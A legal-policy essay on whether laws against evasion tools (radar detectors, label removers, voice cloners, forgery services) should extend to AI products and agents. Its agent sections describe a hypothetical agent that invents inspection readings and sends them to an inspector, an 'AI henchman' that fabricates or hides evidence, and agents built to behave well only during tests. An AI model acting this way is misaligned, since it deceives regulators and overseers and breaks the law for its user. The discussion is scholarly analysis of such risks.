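Almost any photo editor can crop out a label in the corner of a picture, so it would be absurd to ban every tool that can remove one. The Chinese rule relies on the word "maliciously" to avoid this. An ordinary editor is probably safe, while a website that advertises the removal of AI labels is at risk. The rule doesn't say how officials should treat a tool between these two, such as an editor with a button that wipes all hidden data from a file. People use that button for privacy, because the data can reveal where they took a photo.

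Honest users have a lawful alternative to removing the visible label. An AI service may supply content without it if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labeling, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. A film editor can therefore get a picture without the visible label and without buying a remover, which makes it easier to suspect the motives of someone who buys one. But the editor has to reveal their identity to the AI company, whose records may also reveal it to the government.

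### Cloned voices in Tennessee and Congress

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, supported mainly by musicians and in force since July 2024, protects people from unauthorized copies of their voice and likeness. It allows lawsuits over the tool as well as the copy, though it is not about evading enforcement. Anyone who makes available an algorithm, software or other technology is liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness and they know that person did not authorize it.

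The word "algorithm" lets a singer sue over a model before anyone builds it into an app. A voice model trained on one star's recordings and posted online has one function, which is to copy that star's voice. A general voice generator seems to fall outside the law, since its main function is not to copy any particular person. An app that clones whatever voice the user uploads is harder to classify. Its whole function is to copy individuals, but the customer chooses which individual, and many customers clone their own voices.

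The NO FAKES Act, still a proposal in Congress, would create a similar right nationwide. The version introduced in April 2025 borrows copyright law's three tests for lock-breaking tools: what the product is designed for, what other uses it has, and how it is marketed. Under each test, the product must be for making unauthorized copies of a "specifically identified" person.

The marketing test would settle some cases that Tennessee's law leaves open. If the maker of the cloning app advertises that customers can sound exactly like a named singer without permission, the advertisement can make the app subject to the law. A competitor selling the same app to audiobook narrators who want to copy their own voices would not be covered. But neither law would do much against a criminal who clones a bank customer's voice to pass a telephone identity check, unless someone built or advertised the tool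 for copying that customer.

### Britain's offense and the EU's ban

As introduced in February 2025, Britain's Crime and Policing Bill makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The tool can be any program or electronic information "made or adapted" for creating the images, which is broad enough to cover a model, a small file that changes how a general-purpose model behaves, or an app built around either.

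A possession offense works better for models adapted to produce abuse images than it did for radar detectors, because it is hard to imagine a private owner with an innocent reason to have such a model. These models also cause harm directly, whereas a detector only helps drivers get away with speeding.

Safety testers are the main exception because they need to check whether ordinary models can produce such images, and doing so could break the law. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorize AI companies and child-protection groups to do this testing.

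Because the British offense covers models "adapted" for abuse as well as those made for it, it applies to a user who modifies a general-purpose model for that purpose. It does not apply to a company that releases an ordinary image model merely because a determined user could misuse it. Making the images is a crime whatever tool the user chose.

The European Union's AI Act bans "nudification" systems, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. Many of these systems are small apps advertised for this use. A test based on a product's purpose would cover those apps, but not Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that X users were using in January 2026 to undress people in photographs.

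The European Parliament's negotiating position of March 2026 proposed to ban systems that make such images but exempt those with effective measures to stop users from creating them. A company would have to show that it had tried to prevent the abuse and that its measures worked, even if most people used its chatbot for harmless purposes such as homework. A small nudification app could hardly claim the exemption, because making these images is the service it sells.

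### What each law covers

| Law | Tool covered | Advertising | Use | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1028 (US) | Software or files configured or mainly used for making IDs | Can show intent | Making false IDs is a separate crime | Outside, unless someone sets up a copy for forgery |
| China's labeling rules | Tools and services for maliciously removing labels | Can show what a tool is for | Malicious removal | Probably outside |
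| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Models, apps and services mainly for copying a particular person | Can show purpose | Publishing unauthorized copies | Outside |
| NO FAKES Act (proposed) | Products designed for copying an identified person, or with little other use | Enough to bring a product within the law | Publishing unauthorized copies | Outside, unless marketed for it |
| Britain's offense, as drafted | Any program or file made or adapted for abuse images | Covers offers to supply | Making the images is a separate crime | Outside, unless someone adapts it |
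| EU ban, Parliament's version | AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Can show purpose | Covered through the ban on the system | Depends on its safeguards |

Only section 1028 and the Chinese rule directly address fooling someone who checks, and neither covers live face-swapping programs, the product most obviously useful against a bank's video check. A legislature could fill that gap by copying the British wording and banning programs "made or adapted" to defeat identity checks. The ban would cover a seller who adds a feature for defeating those checks to a free face-swapping tool, but not the meme apps in the World Economic Forum's review. It might not cover Haotian if its owners added only a support desk to software that others had built for entertainment. The marketing test in the NO FAKES Act would suit Haotian better, since its owners advertise to scammers.

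None of the purpose tests would reach the coding assistants that helped Kalidasu and Ganapathy build their border. The assistants' makers did not design, adapt or advertise them for defeating plate readers, and such projects are a tiny part of their use. A rule like the one the European Parliament proposed could reach them, but it would be much harder to apply to them than to image systems. Developers can train an image system to refuse to undress people because the forbidden result is visible in the picture. The requests used to build the border were mostly ordinary programming tasks, such as writing a tool to mark the corners of license plates in photographs, which a company that builds parking-garage cameras might also request.

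## Whether the gadget rules carry over to AI

Lawmakers who want to ban AI built for evasion can point to the rules on radar detectors, jammers and plate flippers, but they have to show that the reasons for those rules also apply to software. Legal scholars have written about AI systems that break the law for their users. No published work appears to compare such systems directly with radar detectors, so the argument here comes from the cases and statutes themselves. It has four premises:

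1. A legislature may ban a tool that has no substantial lawful use, without requiring proof that anyone used it.
2. Some AI products are tools of this kind.
3. Courts and regulators can identify them by their design, marketing and use.
4. Banning them would reduce evasion by more than it would cost lawful users.

If all four are true, legislatures have good reason to ban those products. Someone can accept the first three and still oppose a ban, because a lawful, clearly worded ban may achieve very little.

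### Tools with no substantial lawful use

American courts have largely accepted the first premise for gadgets, as D.C.'s judges did for radar detectors in *Smith*. The word "substantial" is necessary because nearly every tool has some lawful use. Plate flippers, for example, can be used lawfully at auto shows. But legislators need evidence of how people use a tool before they dismiss its lawful uses, and the D.C. courts accepted the premise without such evidence.

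Possession offenses are riskier for software than for gadgets, because a driver knows there is a detector on the dashboard, but someone who downloads an AI model can't list everything it can do. An offense of possessing evasive AI should therefore require an intent to use it for evasion, much as the federal law on forgery tools requires an intent to forge. Justice Levin objected in *Gilbert* to punishing the means of an offense more than the offense itself. By that standard, a restaurant owner who subscribes to a forgery service shouldn't face a heavier penalty than one who files a forged record. The seller may deserve a heavier penalty, because a single seller can supply the means for thousands of offenses.

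The second premise is true for a few products, such as OnlyFake's bulk packages of forged identity documents. It is doubtful for the face-swapping programs that fraudsters discuss, since most of them are entertainment software. It is plainly false for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Evasion for good reasons

People sometimes avoid enforcement for reasons others respect. A protester may not want cameras to record their trip to a demonstration, and a dissident may use software to read news sites the government has blocked. A law against any AI product "designed to help users avoid detection by an enforcement body" would cover the dissident's software as well as OnlyFake.

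A legislature can reduce this problem by banning products that falsify records and leaving alone those that only make people harder to watch. Benn Jordan's pattern of dots confuses automated plate readers, but Carscoops notes that the plate is still fully legible in the cameras' pictures. A forged safety record gives its owner no comparable privacy, and it endangers people who rely on it.

This distinction doesn't settle every case, since a refugee may need false papers to escape a violent government. In a country with fair elections and independent courts, it is reasonable to expect people who object to a food-safety rule to challenge it openly. That expectation is unreasonable where the courts obey the government, and AI companies sell to people in both kinds of country. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its AI to break their own jurisdiction's laws, which on its face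 includes censorship laws. It also forbids using the AI to pick out content for a government to censor, but it doesn't clearly permit helping people read censored material.

### Advice and forged records

Unlike a jammer, which emits a signal, a chatbot mostly produces words. One that explains how a tax authority chooses whom to audit gives the user information that a newspaper could print. Banning such answers would raise the same free-speech problem that arose over Michael Friend's "Cops Ahead" sign, and would keep honest taxpayers from learning how the system works.

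But a chatbot answers one person at a time, and that person may already have described a plan to break the law. In Volokh's terms, the answer can be closer to a private tip than to a broadcast. His test of what the speaker knows is hard to apply to a company when no employee reads the millions of conversations people have with its chatbot.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this difficulty by regulating what a product makes or does for its user. A forged inspection record is also made of words, but the Constitution doesn't protect fraud. A ban on services that fabricate such records would still allow a chatbot to explain the inspection rules. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction for another reason, requiring a qualified person to review legal advice about someone's own situation but not general explanations of the law.

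### Identifying the product

Sellers can redesign or relabel a product to escape a definition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines how companies might do this under the European Union's AI Act and calls the practice "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. A company could add a "veneer" of human involvement or traditional software so that its product no longer seems to be an AI system. Companies also classify many of their own systems, which they could exploit.

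A forgery service could use the same trick by paying a clerk to click "approve" on each fake. The simplest remedy is to leave AI out of the law's definition. A ban on services "designed to fabricate inspection records" applies whether a clerk, a template or a neural network fills in the form.

Some legislators prefer to regulate a whole class of technology because, as *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) explains, officials then don't have to prove in each case that a particular use deceived people. Its examples include a US Senate bill that would have removed Section 230 immunity from claims over the use of generative AI, without limiting the change to deepfakes. This approach worked for radar detectors because they all do the same thing. Generative AI has no common purpose, so regulating it as a class would burden a homework chatbot along with a forgery service.

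Use can be easier to prove with an online AI service than with a radar detector. D.C. banned possession of detectors because police could rarely prove use. An online AI service may have a record of every request, and investigators with a warrant could learn what a customer asked for and received. This weakens the case for a possession offense, which mainly makes up for missing evidence of use. Investigators lose this evidence if the seller deletes its records or the customer runs the model at home.

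### When users can switch to another model

Drivers who gave up their radar detectors had no other device at home that did the same job. A person who loses access to a forgery service can try a general-purpose model instead. If it refuses, they can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so anyone can run a copy. Users can modify their copy to stop it from refusing, and no company can cut off their access to it.

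Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leading closed models by 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo trailed by 177. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its general index. The gap is wider for some skills, such as cybersecurity. For that comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch index, on which the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3.

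For most evasion, the gap between open and closed models hardly matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Making up a month of refrigerator temperatures takes a person an afternoon at most. Controls on closed models could delay evasion that needs the very best AI, probably by a few months, but they can't stop people from using AI for simple forgery. A government could try to ban open-weight models, but that would seriously harm their many lawful users. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

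Not everyone will switch, however. Some customers, like Haotian's, pay for convenience although free tools exist. The value of a ban depends on how many of them there are:

net benefit = e × (1 − s) × h − l × v − c

Here e is the number of customers who use the product for evasion, s is the share of them who switch to a substitute, and h is the harm prevented when one of them stops instead of switching. There are l lawful users, each of whom loses v, and enforcing the ban costs c.

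Suppose a government bans a forgery service that has 950 customers who use it to deceive inspectors and 50 who use it lawfully. Each deceptive customer who stops prevents $500 of harm, each lawful customer loses $200, and enforcement costs $100,000. If 60% of the deceptive customers switch to another service, the ban prevents $190,000 of harm at a cost of $110,000, a net benefit of $80,000. If 90% switch, it prevents only $47,500 of harm, which is less than it costs. The ban breaks even if about 77% switch.

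Now suppose the same 950 forgers use a general-purpose chatbot with ten million lawful users. Even if a ban made every forger give up, it would prevent only $475,000 of harm. It would cost the lawful users $10 million if each lost one dollar.

Nobody has measured s for AI evasion products, so the fourth premise is unproven even where the other three hold. Regulators similarly banned radar detectors in trucks without knowing how many truckers would comply. An AI ban has the further problem that people who obey it can still use a lawful product for the same evasion.

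### Whether existing law is enough

A restaurant owner who files forged records is probably already breaking the law, so a new ban may seem unnecessary. Dickinson (2026) makes a general case against new technology laws in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that new inventions provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting statutes are brittle and favor established companies. He would rely instead on long-standing rules about harm, contracts and crime, which judges can adapt gradually.

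The history of radar detectors partly supports him. The old radio laws of Michigan and Britain did not fit a device their drafters had never imagined. A rule against forgery stays useful longer because it doesn't depend on the forger's method. But those failures also show the limits of waiting for judges. Once British judges had ruled that a radar beam was not a message, only Parliament could have restored the ban that ministers thought they had.

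Existing law is weakest against sellers. Prosecutors can charge the restaurant owner over the false record, but to reach the service they must usually show that it meant to help. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that generative AI differs from earlier AI in its training, outputs and supply chain, and that officials will need new tools even to enforce existing laws. The supply chain matters here because one company may train the model, another resell access to it and a third advertise the forgeries. A narrow statute could make the third company responsible without proof of its part in each customer's offense, though it would add much less against the customers themselves.

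### Three products

The first example is an assistant that collects the drunk-driving checkpoints police have announced and reads them out to drivers. It has a substantial lawful use because it spreads the police's own deterrent message, so the argument for banning it fails at the second premise. Unlike Fred Betts, the motoring scout, it doesn't pick out drivers who are already breaking the law, and even Apple's 2011 rule would have allowed it.

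The result could change during a conversation. If a driver says, "I've had five beers. Which way home avoids the police?", the same public list would help a particular person commit a crime. A radar detector sounds the same alarm for everyone, but an AI assistant can refuse this driver and offer to call a taxi. The developer should build in that refusal because it takes nothing away from sober users, even though some drunk drivers will learn not to mention the beer.

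The next product is a service that fabricates inspection records. A restaurant that never checked its refrigerators sends in a blank form and gets back a month of plausible temperatures. The closest precedent is Washington State's ban on software that secretly deletes sales from a cash register's records. The federal forgery law wouldn't cover the service, because a temperature log is not an identification document.

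A few people need invented records. Software developers use them as test data, and trainers use them to teach inspectors to recognize fakes. Developers can work with pages marked "sample", and a statute can exempt trainers. Most other customers want to deceive an inspector, and a product's design and advertising would normally show this. The first three premises therefore hold, and the case for a ban depends on how many customers would switch.

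Finally, suppose the restaurant owner asks a general-purpose chatbot for the same log. The forged page may be identical, but the argument for banning the chatbot would fail at the second premise. The request may also look innocent, since a developer testing kitchen software could type the same words. The purpose is clear only if the owner adds that an inspector is coming tomorrow and nobody kept the log.

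The provider is more likely to catch the forgery service than to catch a single owner. If one account produces temperature logs for 400 restaurants, it probably belongs to a business selling them. The provider can investigate and close that account without judging every request on its wording. Under the reasoning in *Cox*, merely knowing that some customers forge records would not make the provider liable, so a legislature that wants the provider to act would have to require it.

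### The rules AI companies already set

Large AI companies already forbid much of this in their terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services for illicit activities, fraud, deceit or academic dishonesty. Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on November 12 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, is more specific about forgery. It bars customers from creating, buying or selling falsified documents, including fake IDs, licenses, government documents, and financial or employment records. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates violations of law. It also forbids passing off AI content as solely human work in order to deceive, which would apply to some customers of text rewriters.

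All three policies would forbid the forged temperature log. None has a general rule on evading enforcement, so whether they allow a request often depends on whether the underlying conduct is illegal, which can vary by location. Helping someone install a radar detector is unobjectionable in Maryland but may assist an offense in Virginia, and the user may not mention which state the car is in.

The companies enforce these rules themselves. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Anthropic may warn customers, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. OpenAI lets customers appeal, but it decides the appeals itself. Appeals are important because software that looks for forgers will sometimes flag a trainer or a novelist by mistake.

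OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to power their own features. The forgery service could probably present itself as such an app, so OpenAI would have to discover it after it had started selling. Checking every app in advance would catch more of these businesses, but it would also delay thousands of harmless apps.

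OpenAI and Anthropic allow some exceptions to their usage policies. OpenAI can approve a particular partner for an otherwise forbidden use, and Anthropic runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither policy mentions a program for people who train inspectors to spot forgeries, though the same approach would work for them.

### Agents that act for the user

The comparison with gadgets is weaker for AI agents, which can carry out a task without step-by-step instructions. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to "make sure we pass Thursday's inspection". The agent finds the temperature log empty, invents the readings and sends them to the inspector. A purpose test covers neither the owner, who never asked for a forgery, nor the developer, who never designed the agent for evasion.

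*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user loyally and obeys the law only when that is to the user's advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being caught with the drugs. A henchman might fabricate or destroy evidence, and might hide this from its user so the user could plausibly deny knowing. They expect some people to want such agents, because an agent that refuses to break the law is sometimes less useful to its owner.

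"Law-Following AI" proposes that agents should refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The law could place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. One of the paper's sample rules would make it a violation to "knowingly possess an AI agent that is not law following", with exceptions left unspecified. That wording resembles a detector ban, but this rule can't be justified by saying that the agent has no lawful use. Even an "AI henchman", an agent that would break the law for its user, would spend most of its time on ordinary work such as booking deliveries. A better argument is that its owner could switch to a law-following agent and lose little except help with breaking the law.

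This argument works only if good law-following agents are available and regulators can recognize them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing agents before anyone deploys them in the most sensitive roles, especially in government. A dishonest seller could do what Volkswagen did and build an agent that behaves well only during tests. O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain about rules for private users and warn that strict limits on possession could create their own risks.

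The proposal would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them a person's rights. Hernandez Delgado's critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. A simpler approach would ask whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that agents may act in ways that would be very hard for a human, so judges and jurors could struggle with the comparison. The comparison is easy for a forged temperature log.

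O'Keefe and colleagues don't want AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They consider it far more important for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a related worry from a meeting of more than forty scholars. Automatic obedience resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic obedience could also give force to rules that officials rarely apply and that legislators never expected them to apply strictly.

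A duty not to give inspectors false evidence avoids much of this trouble because the rule is fairly clear and honest users seldom have a reason to break it. An agent could help an owner argue that a fine is unfair, or explain what the inspector may demand, and still refuse to invent the log. The *Law-Following AI* article supports this priority in its discussion of agents that judge legality by predicting a court's decision. Such an agent should not count its ability to hide evidence as a reason to expect a favorable ruling.

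### Six policies compared

A legislature has several alternatives to an outright ban. They would affect the three products differently:

| Policy | Published-checkpoint assistant | Record-forging service | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | No effect | Illegal to sell | No effect |
| Ban on marketing | No effect unless advertised to drunk drivers | Harder for customers to find | No effect unless advertised for forgery |
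| Heavier penalty for use in an offense | Little effect | Deters customers | Deters users who forge |
| Authorized users only | Pointless, since the information is public | Allows sales to trainers | Unworkable for everyday tasks |
| Duties on gatekeepers | Refusal to guide drivers who say they are drunk | Loss of model access and payment services | Refusals and closed accounts, except for downloaded models |
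| Enforcement that is harder to evade | Police can move an unannounced checkpoint | Forged logs lose their value | Forged logs lose their value |

Banning tools by their purpose and banning their marketing work best together, for the same reason that copyright law considers both how a tool is designed and how it is marketed. Neither ban will shut down a service in a country that won't cooperate, but both make it riskier for local companies to promote it.

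Heavier penalties for using a tool in an offense don't burden lawful users. The plate laws that Security Business describes take this approach by raising a misdemeanor to a felony when the driver hid the plate during a crime. Suppose forged logs cut a restaurant's chance of a $1,000 fine from 10% to 2%. An extra $4,000 fine for the forgery restores the expected penalty to $100. Unlike with a higher basic fine, only restaurants that forged logs would pay more. The rule also applies equally whether the forger used a purpose-built service, a chatbot or a downloaded model. But inspectors can impose the extra fine only if they recognize the forgery, and good forgeries are made to avoid detection.

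Restricting a product to authorized users suits tools with a small professional market, such as the devices that change traffic lights for ambulances. It would also suit a program that makes realistic fakes for training inspectors. A general-purpose model has a much broader market, and the burden of checking every user's identity and purpose, even for help with a spreadsheet, would far outweigh the benefit.

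Gatekeepers can act faster than courts, but the removal of ICEBlock shows how officials can abuse that speed. A statute could limit gatekeepers' duty to closing services that fabricate official records, require a written reason, and let the business appeal to a court. Officials would then have less excuse for making demands privately. Gatekeepers should not have to detect every forged page, because that would give them a strong incentive to refuse innocent requests that resemble forgery.

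Only better enforcement does much about downloaded models. A food inspector could require a sealed sensor that records the refrigerator's temperature and sends it directly to the agency, much as researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. A restaurant owner would then gain nothing from a perfect fake log. Agencies could also refuse filings from AI agents that lack a certificate of law-following behavior, an idea O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for dealings between agents. But the owner could still type in the false figures by hand.

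Sensors cost money, and honest restaurants would have to buy them too. Constantly monitoring people is also more intrusive than monitoring refrigerators. *AI and Microdirectives*, an essay on Schneier's website, describes hypothetical AI systems that tell people all day how to cross the street or how fast to drive, and record every failure to comply as evidence. A government that put a similar sensor in every car could make radar detectors useless, but it would also have a record of every trip.
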